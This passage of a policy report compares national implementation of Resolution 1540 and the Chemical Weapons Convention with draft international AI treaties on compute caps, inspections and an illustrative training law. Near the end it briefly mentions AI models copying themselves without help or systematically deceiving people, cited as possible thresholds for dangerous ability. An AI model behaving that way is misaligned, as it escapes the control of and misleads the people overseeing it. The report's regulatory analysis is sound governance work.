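Nearly every country has border controls, presumably because nearly all had a customs service long before 2004, but far fewer have lists of the materials to control. In 2016, at least 71 states had border controls for chemical materials but no recorded list of the chemicals officers should look for. The resolution's failure to supply its own list therefore had practical consequences.

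One figure in the table, the committee's count of states with export control laws for biological materials, fell by ten between 2011 and 2016, although the committee's paper describes a "steady increase" in export and border controls. Repeals are probably not the cause, as with the fall in one of the OPCW's figures. The experts may have read the same statutes more strictly the second time, or someone may have made a mistake. Either way, small changes in these totals are weak evidence of whether countries are passing laws.

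Several other areas also lagged in 2016. For biological materials, implementation was weakest on accounting for them and keeping them secure in storage and transport. The committee saw little or no improvement in the security of chemical shipments and the physical protection of chemical plants. Governments had added nuclear laws faster than means of enforcing them. Very few states had a law aimed at the financing of weapons proliferation. Most relied on laws against terrorist financing that might also cover it, but these could miss a dealer who sells purely for profit.

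Later percentages will not be directly comparable with these because the committee approved a new template in 2017 that was meant to have fewer cells. In August 2025, South Korea's representative suggested that the committee consider whether the new template keeps up with new technology. Progress on export controls has been slow in some regions. In Southeast Asia, six of the eleven ASEAN members had an export control law by March 2026, almost 22 years after the Council made such controls compulsory.

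The long list of measures also has no order of priority. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, criticizes the committee for giving every obligation equal weight. A government with only one lawyer available gets no advice on whether to start with a ban on biological weapons or a rule on goods in transit. According to the study, governments tend to start with what they already care about or can most easily get help with. An AI treaty body could do better by naming the two or three provisions that every country should pass first.

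### Action plans and requests for help

A government that wants to fill the gaps can write a voluntary action plan. By October 2025 the committee had received 48 plans and updates from 39 states, about a fifth of the UN's membership. Costa Rica is preparing one. It held a first workshop in August 2025 and a second, funded by Germany, in April 2026, with more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions. The number of ministries helps explain why these laws take so long, since officials responsible for customs, health, transport and banking may each control part of the work. The Stimson Center considers the contact between ministries a useful result of reporting in its own right.

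Experts and committee members also visit countries that invite them. They made 21 visits between 2011 and early 2016, and some led directly to a first report or an action plan. Governments can also learn from each other. The Philippines and Singapore reviewed each other's export controls, and Botswana and South Africa held a similar exercise in 2025.

A state that needs outside help sends a request to the committee, which passes it to governments and organizations that have offered assistance. Any of them can reply. The committee called matching requests with offers one of its most challenging functions. By 2016, 59 states had asked for help, and half of the 16 international organizations registered as providers had officially responded to specific requests. In November 2024 the committee approved changes to make the process faster.

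In October 2025 the committee listed 46 states and 20 organizations willing to help, but it had received only five requests for help in the previous year. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* (2025), a log of additions to its website, records requests from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala that year.

Many countries may still need help. Officials must know what is missing from their laws before they can write a useful request, and the governments with the largest gaps often have the fewest people who could work that out. Some governments also get help directly from a donor without telling the committee. Offers of help do not always include money. UNODA pays for its 1540 work with voluntary contributions from donors such as Japan, Norway and the European Union, and in March 2026 UN officials described competition for such funds as increasingly tough.

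An AI treaty body that waited for countries to request help would probably hear least from those with the weakest laws. It would do better to read each country's statute itself and send an offer of help that names the missing clauses.

### Why some states have done more than others

Coverage varied widely by region in 2016. Western European and similar states had 85 per cent of the possible measures on record, and Eastern Europe had 80 per cent. Asia and the Pacific had 41 per cent, Latin America and the Caribbean 39 per cent, and Africa 28 per cent. The last three regions also have the lowest coverage in the OPCW's record, in the same order. Conditions in a country therefore seem to matter more than whether its government accepted the duty or the Council imposed it.

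Lack of capacity is the most obvious of these conditions. The Stimson Center found that poorer countries struggle to decide what to do first because treaties, UN resolutions and export control groups impose overlapping requirements. It cites a survey of the officials governments had named as contact points for the resolution. In 2020, 123 states had named one. The survey reached 105 of these officials and 34 replied, many of whom had difficulty with reporting or were unsure of their role. The officials who did not reply were probably no better prepared. By March 2026, 157 states had named a contact point, but naming an official does not provide the time or staff to do the work.

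The committee also found that states with more nuclear energy had adopted more of the measures on nuclear materials. One region had more than 600 nuclear facilities and another had four. The correlation has at least two explanations. A country with reactors has something to protect, and it already employs engineers and lawyers who understand the rules. Both explanations would apply to AI, because countries with large data centres would have more reason to pass a law and more people able to write it.

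States may also be more likely to legislate when an outside organization repeatedly prompts them. Most states have agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which encourage them to pass nuclear laws, and the OPCW does similar work for chemicals. The Biological Weapons Convention leads to fewer binding rules on the security of materials, and the committee advised readers to consider this when interpreting the low biological figures. This explanation fits the pattern of 51, 50 and 42 per cent quite well, though biological materials are also harder to control because so many hospitals and laboratories hold them.

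Regional organizations may also have helped. The African Union called for more work on the resolution in January 2013, and Africa's figure rose by 10 per cent between 2011 and 2016. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which committed to the resolution in 2009, recorded an average increase of 12 per cent. But these figures do not isolate the effect of encouragement. States with few measures in 2011 generally improved by about 12 per cent, and they had more room to improve. Part of the rise may also be due to the experts' own searches for laws that governments had never reported.

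Trade concerns can lead governments to favor export controls or to object to them. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, a senior ASEAN official linked the need for controls to the region's growing role in global supply chains. A country that wants to import sensitive technology also has a reason to show that it will not let the technology leak. Other governments see the controls as a barrier. China's representative told the Council in August 2025 that developing countries should be free of restrictions on peaceful technology, and Pakistan's warned that groups of exporters must avoid "cartelization".

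Fear of an attack should matter in theory, but the regional figures don't help test this. The committee's 2016 paper mentions improvised chemical weapons in the Middle East, but the UN's Asia-Pacific group combines Iraq, where the threat was immediate, with islands thousands of miles away. A better test would compare countries of similar wealth and industry that had received a committee visit with those that had not. Even then, the committee visits only by invitation, so the countries it visited may already have been more willing to act.

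On the whole, capacity and industry look like the strongest explanations, and outside encouragement seems to help governments that are already willing.

### Consensus and the dispute over the experts

The committee's consensus rule applies even to small decisions. A proposal from the experts goes to all fifteen members and takes effect only if none of them objects. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing on the Council's meetings, describes a long disagreement about this procedure. The United States wants the committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia insists that the experts act under the committee's strict direction. The experts also have no agreed mandate to approach a government that has not contacted them first.

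In 2025 the disagreement stopped part of the committee's work. Council members had not agreed on a chair, so whichever country held the Council's monthly presidency filled in. The committee did not announce a chair on its website until 2 June, when it named Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba. Members also went through six revisions of a programme of work for the year but never adopted one.

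The members publicly blamed one another at a Council meeting that August. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the American representative accused Russia of keeping the experts away from events, particularly those with Western sponsors or on subjects such as synthetic pathogens and chemical weapons investigations. He also accused China of blocking the programme of work by spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade. China rejected the accusation. Britain complained of "unwarranted objections" from some members but did not name them.

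Russia replied that the committee should not exercise control or oversight, and that states' duties under the resolution must not become a pretext for interfering in their internal affairs. This objection has some basis in the mandate, because the Council asked the committee to report on implementation and gave it no power to investigate. But an expert who explains the resolution at a workshop, with the host's agreement, is not exercising oversight, and Russia's reading would leave the experts little to do beyond updating tables.

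In September 2025 the committee adopted its first technical reference guide, on export controls, fourteen years after the Council had suggested such a document. The guide, which is voluntary, covers laws, licences and control lists, areas where many states need advice. In December the committee agreed on how to conduct the 2027 review. It held only four formal meetings in the year to October 2025, compared with an average of almost seven a year from 2011 to 2016.

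The start of 2026 was easier in one respect, because the other members accepted, with minor changes, a programme of work drafted by Britain, a vice-chair since 2011. In an interview in UNODA's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026), the British official Laura Navalta explained that the draft deliberately avoided areas that could cause disagreement. That was probably the only way to get a programme, but it left the dispute over the experts unresolved. In mid-March the committee again had no chair, so the United States briefed the Council as that month's president.

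The experts are updating all 193 matrices for the 2027 review. Three of their nine posts were vacant in March, so each of the remaining six experts had about 32 countries to cover. Governments had until the end of May to send new information, and cuts to UN staff have slowed translation. If the review is late or lacks detail, the vacancies will be part of the reason. Members can keep posts empty by objecting to candidates, without opposing the review.

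Negotiators of an AI treaty should expect the same behaviour, because the countries with the most advanced AI will want a say over anyone who assesses their laws. Negotiators could reverse the voting rule, so that the treaty's staff would publish their assessment of each law unless a large majority of members voted to stop them, as with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could also let staff stay in their posts until members agreed on successors, so that a single government could not weaken the office by refusing every candidate.

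## What draft AI treaties take from the chemical weapons model and Resolution 1540

Draft AI treaties borrow more from the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections than from its rules on national law. The three drafts compared here would bar governments from permitting training runs above an exact number of operations. They are vaguer about the laws a government would need to stop a company from carrying out such a run, and none requires states to report the laws they have passed.

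### What the 2023 compute cap treaty asks states to enact

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) draws on the CWC, the NPT and another proposal for an AI treaty. Under this draft, states would prohibit AI systems, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They would regulate systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, requiring developers and users to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, outside audits and information security.

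Like Article I of the CWC, the ban lists the acts it covers: development, deployment, transfer, possession and use. Possession would be the hardest of these to put into a criminal code. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that anyone can download. A statute that repeated the draft word for word would make it a crime to keep a copy of that model for any purpose, because the compute cap has no purpose test like the CWC's.

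The definition of FLOP would also cause problems in court. Miotti counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, while developers commonly train with 16-bit or shorter numbers. Criminal courts tend to read offences narrowly, so a defendant could argue that most of a training run did not count.

States would have other duties that require domestic powers. They would have to monitor AI development, report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, declare where large concentrations of advanced hardware are, and protect whistleblowers. They would also have to test emergency plans, for example by showing that they could halt a training run as it crossed the limit. A ministry would need legal authority over the company running the data centre to do that.

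Yet the draft has no equivalent of the CWC's Article VII. It calls for "appropriate measures" of enforcement but does not require penal laws, a National Authority or jurisdiction over nationals abroad, all of which the CWC requires. Even with these requirements, about a third of the CWC's members still have incomplete laws. Under Miotti's text, nobody could count such gaps, because there would be no agreed minimum to compare national laws with.

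### The limits in the 2025 draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four MIRI researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would then join. A technical body would run the coalition day to day.

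| Activity | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Chip clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities, under continuous monitoring |

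Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work, cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The cluster limit would therefore apply to many universities and small firms as well as large developers. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because 16 chips would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training.

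Scher and colleagues also avoid the problem with possession in Miotti's draft. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, so they would ban only substantial further training.

Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and give the technical body a register of the chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. The deadline is still very short. The United States took 18 months after ratification to pass its chemical weapons law and another 14 to issue the main regulations, and that law did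 not make companies move their property. A state without a statute ready would probably miss the deadline, because owners could refuse to cooperate.

As Scher and colleagues mention, American law has one tool for this, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. They do not say how the government would enforce the approval rule for mid-sized training runs, under which an American developer would need a Chinese inspector's signature and a Chinese developer would need an American inspector's. Either inspector could refuse, and the draft provides no appeal. Each country's statute would have to make a foreign official's refusal binding on its own companies, which many legislators would find hard to accept.

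MIRI researchers also contributed to a second version of the treaty, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under this version, an international agency reviews the training run, and the developer may go ahead if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days. This procedure would be easier to write into national law because companies already know similar ones from other regulators.

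Both versions allow the head of the international body to change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change can last up to 30 days before the governing council decides whether to keep it. This would avoid delays like the one after the CWC's members revised Schedule 1. But if a national law followed the treaty's current limit, a developer could lawfully start a training run and be committing an offence a day later, so the law would need to give developers notice and a short time to stop.

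### Penalties for research, but not for training

Article IX of the November draft is the provision closest to Article VII of the CWC. Each state "creates or empowers a domestic agency" to stay in contact with researchers, punish those who do restricted research and receive reports of accidental discoveries. States must pass or amend any statutes needed to impose the penalties, which must be proportionate and strong enough to deter.

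This duty covers only research. The articles on training runs and chip clusters tell states to ban the former and control the latter, but they do not mention an agency, a statute or a penalty, so a government could claim to comply by adopting a licensing rule and a small fine. Criminal law is better suited to the training limit than to the research restrictions, because a prosecutor can use records to prove that a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Restricted research includes any improvement in training methods "that would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and a jury would have to decide whether an untested idea fits that description.

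The research ban could produce cases like *Bond*. The draft would require states to prevent people from helping with prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing. In the United States, a law against such publishing would face a First Amendment challenge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that American courts never settled whether a similar rule on nuclear secrets is constitutional. Their text exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

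Both versions would set up an international office to answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies. That would help if national laws also protected anyone who relied on its answers.

The domestic agency would have many people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that 70,000 people attend the main conferences. By comparison, Britain's National Authority for chemical weapons contacts about 350 organizations a year. An agency could perhaps get to know the 5,000, but it would depend on employers and informants for information about the rest.

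Another clause would be risky to copy into a criminal code. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This avoids arguments about motive between governments, but in a criminal trial the court would have to assume that an engineer who had miscounted operations was trying to create superintelligence.

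For Article IX, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on nuclear precedents. They cite the US Energy Department's oversight of nuclear researchers, the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. They cite none of the laws that implement the CWC, and MIRI's 2026 summary gives the same nuclear examples. Nuclear law is a reasonable model for keeping research secret, which chemical weapons laws mostly do not attempt. But chemical weapons laws provide far more examples of a national office that collects figures from private companies and penalizes those that hide them.

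The American chemical weapons law appears elsewhere in the draft, in the notes on moving chips into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues write that the 1998 Act and the Commerce Department's regulations "ensured U.S. entities were in compliance". Their statement leaves out the three years when no inspector could enter an American commercial plant, and the President's power to refuse inspections.

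The draft improves on Article VII in two ways. It covers research that is split between countries, for example when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop the part within its jurisdiction, which partly closes the CWC's gap on companies that act abroad. States would also have to outlaw retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offer them asylum. However, the draft does not expressly require states to prosecute citizens for what they do abroad, so an engineer could still move to a country outside the treaty.

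### Who could start a challenge inspection

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the CWC. A state could request an inspection of any suspected site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the proposal reverses the CWC's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes to stop it. An AI inspection would need the council's approval, which would be much harder to get in one of the two MIRI-linked versions than in the other.

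| | November 2025 draft | Book website draft | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members | 41 states |
| Rule | Consensus to start | Majority to start | Three-quarters to stop |
| Fewest members that can prevent an inspection | 1 | 8 | 31 |

The CWC also bars the accuser and the accused from taking part in the decision, but neither AI draft has this rule. Under the November text, China and the United States could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory. Together they could order an inspection of any other treaty member, which would have no vote. A middle-sized country with large data centres, such as France or Japan, might well ask for a seat on the council before it joined. The draft allows the council to grow, but if the consensus rule stayed, each new council member would also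 have a veto.

Scher and colleagues have a partial answer. American and Chinese inspectors would already be present at declared clusters, and each country would use its own satellites and spies to look for others. The technical body would pass all its findings to both governments. These arrangements would work fairly well for known data centres, but an accused government could refuse a challenge inspection of a site it had not declared.

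The book website's majority rule is more credible because the permanent members would have seats but no veto over inspections. It is still weaker than the CWC's rule, because a state that abstained or stayed away would help the accused. Both versions limit each country to 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the number, and both require the inspected state to approve the inspectors. A government could use that approval to delay inspections, though the international body would keep lists of people approved in advance.

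The 24-hour deadline would be hard to meet under American law. If a site's owner refused entry during a CWC challenge inspection, government lawyers would have up to five days to obtain a criminal warrant. The AI drafts would allow one day and do not mention warrants. Unless Congress created a faster procedure, the United States would break the treaty whenever a judge needed more time.

### One developer for everyone

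In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only project allowed to build the most advanced AI. Miotti describes it as an international organization that would oversee a moratorium on development above a set amount of compute. The consortium would remain exclusive only as long as every country with enough chips used national law to stop its own companies from competing.

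This is easy to overlook, as Miotti's own treaty shows. It provides for an international agency that would study very powerful AI and learn how to control it, but the article banning such systems doesn't exempt the agency. If the host country copied the ban into its criminal code, the agency's researchers could be breaking the law. A national statute would need a narrow exemption, like the CWC's permission for one small government-approved facility to make Schedule 1 chemicals.

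In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes relying more on control of chips than on criminal law. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a partnership with companies and later bring the remaining projects into it. A government would let a company gather enough chips for such a run only if the company accepted oversight. Belfield expects cost to exclude most others anyway. By 2030 the largest run could need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and a data centre that draws five gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear power plants.

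Belfield's proposal is also the best of these at dealing with countries that fail to pass the required laws. An international agency would check each country's rules on advanced AI, and countries without a certified system could not import the newest chips. Neither the OPCW nor the 1540 Committee can withhold anything so valuable from a government that fails to legislate. The threat would work on importers, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and a shrinking effect on China as its own chip industry grows.

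The agency would also need a strict standard of evidence. If it accepted a general constitutional clause, as the 1540 Committee sometimes does in its matrices, the certificate would not show that anyone could stop an illegal training run.

### What researchers have taken from the OPCW

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the OPCW with four other security arrangements. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical experts who can keep up with the field, and benefits that give states a reason to join. The OPCW's council reserves some seats for the countries with the most advanced chemical industry in each region, and the paper suggests that leading AI powers might similarly get permanent seats or extra votes.

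The draft AI treaties mention that each CWC member must have a National Authority and suitable legislation, but they take no lesson from this requirement. This omission is serious because private companies would own most of the sites to be verified, and inspectors would need a national law allowing them to enter.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats the CWC as one of the strongest precedents for a system that could pause AI training worldwide. It compares chips to the precursors of chemical weapons, since both have legitimate uses and regulators can control them before anyone makes the dangerous product. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because few companies can make them, whereas a precursor such as isopropanol is a common solvent. But chips, unlike precursors, are not used up and can train models for years, so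 checking them at the border is not enough.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would deal with this by registering each powerful chip at the factory and following it from owner to owner. Customs officers would seize unregistered chips. As the Belgian exports showed, the officers would need direct access to the register.

They would also build enforcement into the hardware, so that a chip would stop or slow down if its licence lapsed or its owner broke the rules. A regulator could then act without waiting for a trial. National laws would still be needed to make manufacturers include the feature and to give owners a way to contest a mistaken shutdown. The plan would do little about chips already in use because, as Scher and colleagues point out, owners could decline to install new software on them.

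Al Ramiah and colleagues overstate the OPCW's effectiveness when they write that its methods make covert chemical weapons programmes difficult to maintain without detection. Syria hid part of its programme for more than a decade after joining the CWC, and no state has used challenge inspections, which they list among those methods. They do acknowledge that the system has struggled with powerful or uncooperative governments. Their discussion of the CWC leaves out Article VII and the countries that have not passed the laws it requires.

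### Adding AI to Resolution 1540, or copying its method

The Security Council could extend Resolution 1540 to AI that helps terrorists make or deliver weapons of mass destruction. It could also use the same legal power to order every country to ban large training runs by companies. Laws passed under an extended Resolution 1540 would target people who misuse AI to build weapons, while a ban on training runs would also bind developers with no interest in weapons.

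Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues for extending Resolution 1540 to AI's effect on the development and spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution already covers an autonomous drone specially designed to carry such a weapon, because it defines "means of delivery" to include unmanned systems. Punzi argues that the resolution only covers technology made for weapons, which leaves a gap for AI with both civilian and military uses.

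The gap is smaller than that, because the resolution's "related materials" include technology that could be used for these weapons and is on a national control list. A government could already add certain AI models to its list. States must also prohibit assistance to anyone who makes such a weapon, whatever tools the helper uses. An amendment would mainly affect companies that supply a capable model without knowing what the customer intends. For them, the Council would have to specify which models to control and what checks to make, or it would repeat the resolution's failure to provide a list.

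Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, focuses more on AI-enabled weapons themselves, such as the drones and loitering munitions used in Libya, and suggests either updating Resolution 1540 or creating a separate UN resolution on emerging technologies. A separate resolution seems wiser because these weapons are not necessarily nuclear, chemical or biological, and many of their parts are ordinary commercial goods. Many states also still have not passed all the laws that Resolution 1540 requires, and adding a fourth type of weapon would give their overstretched officials more laws to draft.

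Neither Punzi nor Nicolini proposes a Security Council order against training. The treaty drafts do not have the Council make law either. Miotti would have states report suspected dangerous projects to the Council, and Scher and colleagues list an appeal to it among the steps to try before sabotage or military force.

A Council order could nevertheless fill a gap in the November draft, which relies on sanctions, diplomatic pressure and access to chips to bring in other countries. If the United States and China had already agreed on limits, they could ask the Council to make every state apply those limits to companies on its territory. They would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. Passing the order might take months, while a worldwide treaty could take many years.

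The order would not replace the treaty. If it followed Resolution 1540, it would have no inspectors and would exempt any company acting with a government's authority, and countries would probably be just as slow to pass the national laws it required.

### Software, chips and the major powers

One objection to all these borrowings is that AI is software. Nicolini points out that people can copy, transfer or leak an AI model at very little cost, whereas a government can lock up a nerve agent. MIRI accepts that software is considerably harder to control than nuclear weapons, but says a treaty should control the hardware instead. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to make the most advanced ones. Belfield adds that many steps in this supply chain involve one to three companies, compared with 6 to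 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls.

This is a good reply for the largest training runs, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker for small clusters. They expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but think the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips, which is well above their own limit of 16. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

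Better training methods would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would fall below the monitoring threshold in just over four years. They therefore propose restricting research, though they say this is normally a bad idea. They are right that a limit on computation alone would not hold, but their treaty then depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest of its bans to enforce.

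Controls on training also come too late for a dangerous model that already exists, so Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains one. In August 2025 they judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do enough research by themselves to bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could focus on training. They warned that the longer AI improved before a treaty took effect, the harder monitoring would become, perhaps to the point of being impossible. A treaty signed now would have to regulate more of what people do with finished models than their draft does.

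The other main objection is that the United States and China would not bind themselves. Scher and colleagues agree that neither was worried enough to do so in mid-2025. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, because a government would then gain nothing by building it first. In its 2026 summary, MIRI adds that political will often seems absent until an alarming event or public pressure suddenly creates it. Its researchers suggest starting with smaller steps, such as setting up hotlines, sharing information about data centres, and giving advance notice of large training runs.

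The treaty also accommodates the two governments by giving each a veto, its own inspectors, and gentler checks on military and intelligence data centres. These concessions make agreement more likely but leave fewer ways to hold either country to its commitments. Wasil and colleagues found that agreements between two powers can avoid the deadlock of larger bodies but can still collapse when relations worsen. Russia stopped American nuclear inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

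The CWC is somewhat encouraging because the United States did destroy its chemical weapons. But Congress let the President refuse inspections under the treaty, even though the country was already giving up the weapons it banned. Many politicians see advanced AI as a source of wealth and military strength, so they would probably demand at least as much freedom to refuse inspections.

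## A worked example: an AI training law built on the chemical weapons model

The OPCW's *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) sets out a law of 28 short articles with which a state with no chemical industry can meet the treaty's minimum requirements. The longer 2010 version adds the rules for industry. The bill below adapts both to AI. It is an illustration written for this report, and no government has proposed it. It assumes a treaty that, as Scher and colleagues suggest, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, and requires registration of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips.

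| Subject | Chemical weapons clause | AI clause in the illustrative bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Chemical weapon, toxic chemical, precursor, permitted purposes | Training run, operation, cluster, developer, cluster operator |
| Main offence | Developing, making, holding, transferring or using a chemical weapon | Carrying out a run above the treaty limit, or knowingly supplying the computing power for one |
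| Penalties | Prison or fines, with the amounts left blank | Prison for knowing or reckless offenders; company fines tied to turnover |
| Reach abroad | The state's nationals | Nationals, companies incorporated in the state and their subsidiaries |
| Licences | Production of Schedule 1 chemicals | Runs above 10²² FLOP |
| Declarations | Past and expected activity with listed chemicals | A register of clusters, and a report before each licensed run |
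| Inspector access | Presumed consent, then a warrant | The same, plus a duty to preserve logs |
| Confidentiality | A ban on disclosure, with three exceptions | The same, and no copy of a model leaves the site |
| National Authority | One office for contact with the OPCW | One office that also adds up each developer's computing use |
| Changes to the lists | By regulation, or by reference to the treaty | By reference to the treaty's current limit |

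### How quickly a cluster reaches the limits

An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, 10²⁴ operations take about 702,000 chip-hours, however the developer divides the work.

| Cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years |
| 160 H100s | 44 hours | 6 months |
| 2,000 H100s | 3.5 hours | 15 days |
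| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

These times depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years for 16 chips because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. The bill adopts their counting rule, under which an operation on 8-bit numbers counts in full, so a developer cannot fit more operations under the limit by using shorter numbers.

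A register of clusters would show officials that the 2,000 chips exist but not what they are being used for. If the owner updated it every 90 days, a developer could finish six runs of the banned size between updates. The yearly declarations on the OPCW's checklist for legislators suit a factory that makes the same product for years, but they would be much too slow here. The bill therefore requires the developer to report each run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, giving the sites, number of chips, dates and expected number of operations.

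The smallest cluster in the table has 16 chips and doesn't have to be registered, but a training run on it would pass the approval threshold in 18 days. The duty to seek approval therefore has to fall on the person who trains the model. Scher and colleagues propose in-person approval by American and Chinese inspectors, which seems excessive for so small a cluster. Under the bill, the developer fills in an online form and may start training after ten working days unless officials object. A developer who ignored the form would be hard to catch, because inspectors would have no reason to visit. Officials would have to rely on information from employees and chip sellers, and on the threat of a penalty.

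Small clusters in different buildings can also work together. Ten groups of 16 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in six months. The bill therefore treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are. It also adds together all the training that contributes to one model, because otherwise a company could use 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations legally by splitting the training into five stages of 3 × 10²³. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the bill keeps the separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training. If their original training counted, anyone who adjusted a large published model would commit an offence.

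Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, and *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, notes that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use. A provider knows how many chip-hours a customer has bought but often not what the customer is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at half of 10²⁴ FLOP would come at about 351,000 H100-hours. A customer could avoid it by renting 100,000 hours from each of eight providers. The bill therefore requires providers to check the identity of large customers and report their chip-hours to the National Authority, which adds up each customer's total across providers.

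According to Ansari, a US presidential order of October 2023 required reporting of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until another order revoked it in January 2025. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. An unreported cluster just below it could have passed the limit assumed here in an afternoon.

### An outcome or a number

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A legislature could make it a crime to develop such a system, without setting numerical thresholds. This offence would have the advantage of covering the real danger, however a developer produced it.

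*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that if a law defines the forbidden system by the catastrophe it causes, nobody can enforce it until the catastrophe has happened. This objection is a little unfair to the definition above, which depends on what a system could do, not on what it has done. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that a system could destroy humanity, and no court could safely test that. The evidence would be even weaker before training because, as Scher and colleagues accept, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

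*What could a policy banning AGI look like* asks whether a vague definition would matter, given that courts manage with vague terms in other areas, such as the line between murder and manslaughter. The lawyer answers that society can survive a mistaken verdict in a murder trial, but perhaps not a mistake about AI. Engineers also need to know whether a training run is legal before they start it, and under a vague definition a company's lawyers could defend almost any project as falling short of superintelligence.

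The lawyer would prefer thresholds based on dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help or systematically deceive people, and warns that companies will find ways around a limit on compute. That warning is justified, since a company could split a training run into stages. But the precedents in the essay support physical thresholds that an inspector can measure before anyone builds a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile's capacity to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A developer can test a model for deception only after at least part of the training is over, and by then someone may have copied the model.

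The bill therefore defines the criminal offence by the numerical limit and bases an administrative power on the model's abilities. If tests during a licensed run reveal a dangerous ability, the National Authority can order the developer to pause, even if the run is far below the limit. Ignoring the order is a crime. A vague standard does less harm in an order that a company can contest than in an offence that can send an engineer to prison. The difficulty in *Bond* came from a vague standard in a criminal offence.

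The bill also has to specify the offender's state of mind. The OPCW's 2010 kit leaves a blank for this and suggests "intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, or with gross negligence". The lawyer wants strict liability, which applies whether or not the company meant to break the rule, and points out that American law already treats unlicensed exports of restricted software this way. Strict liability makes sense for late reports and missing licences, where the penalty is a fine. For a prison sentence, the bill requires proof that the person knew the run would exceed the limit or recklessly ignored the risk. An engineer whose run went over by accident would have a defence if they stopped it and reported it within 24 hours.

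### Penalties, copies and companies abroad

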